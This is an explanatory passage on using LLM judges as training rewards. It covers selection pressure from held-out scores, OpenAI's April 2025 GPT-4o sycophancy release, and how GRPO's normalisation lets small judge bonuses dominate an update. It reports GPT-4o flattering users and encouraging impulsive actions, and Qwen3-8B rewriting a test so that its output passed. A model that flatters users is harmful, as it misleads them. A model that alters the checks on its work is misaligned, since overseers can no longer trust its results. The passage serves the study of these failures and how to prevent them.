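Selecting on held-out scores exerts much weaker pressure than training does. In the example, the developer acts on 30 held-out averages, while training acts on 600,000 separate scores. But the pressure accumulates over successive projects, and the developer can't detect it from the held-out score, since that is the score they are selecting for.

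A developer can limit the problem by setting the stopping rule in advance and reserving some human labelling for the final model. The developer can then use the residual test to check whether the held-out judge overrates that model.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A separate reading helps little if nobody acts on it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

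The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which compare users of a new version with users of the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

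The favourable results from the new reward and the A/B test were less independent than they looked. Both depended on what users liked at the time, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The testers had no score to support their concern, but it didn't depend on users' approval. It was a reason to investigate further, for example by describing the same bad plan to the old and new models and counting how often each endorsed it.

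OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. These commitments don't show how well the new process works, but under the new policy, the testers' concerns could have stopped the release.

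The case also complicates Dietz's argument that human judgement is the one thing developers can't build into a system, because OpenAI built people's thumbs-up ratings into the reward. Human judgement is a useful check only if it is newly collected, stays out of training, and comes from people with enough time and knowledge to notice what is wrong.

### Adviser or reward?

Wahi argued in September 2026 that judges should only ever be advisers in training, and that exact checks should overrule them. In programming, for example, tests could decide whether a program works, and a judge's opinion of its readability would matter only among programs that pass.

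A developer might try to limit a judge's influence by giving 1 point for passing the tests and up to 0.1 for readability, so that no failing program can outscore a passing one. But GRPO can undo that limit because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can give a trivial difference as much effect as a large one. If four programs all pass and score 1.10, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.00, the judge's small bonus determines the whole update. This will happen more often as the policy improves and more groups of programs pass. Without the division, the advantages are only +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, so the judge's influence stays small.

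Exact checks also have to be secure. The reward in the number puzzle came from running a program, not from a learned judge, but Qwen3-8B still exploited it because it could rewrite the test.

The case for using judges as rewards is that many tasks have no exact check, and training on a judge can still bring real improvements. In experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, training with even the unrepaired rubrics raised all three models' scores on BiGGen-Bench, a broad test of language models, and their win rates on AlpacaEval. LLM graders produced those scores, but Dietz reports that people also prefer the results when retrieval systems use LLM judges. A rule that judges may only advise would give up these gains on tasks that have no exact check.

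Many tasks fall between the two. For the antibiotics question, software could check that any dose in the answer matches a medical reference and that any guideline it cites exists. Those checks could come first, as Wahi's position requires. They wouldn't detect an unclear answer or a missing important warning, and an answer with no doses or citations would pass them all. A developer who wants to train the model on clarity and completeness still needs a judge to provide the reward, and needs doctors to read some of the new answers before deciding whether to continue.
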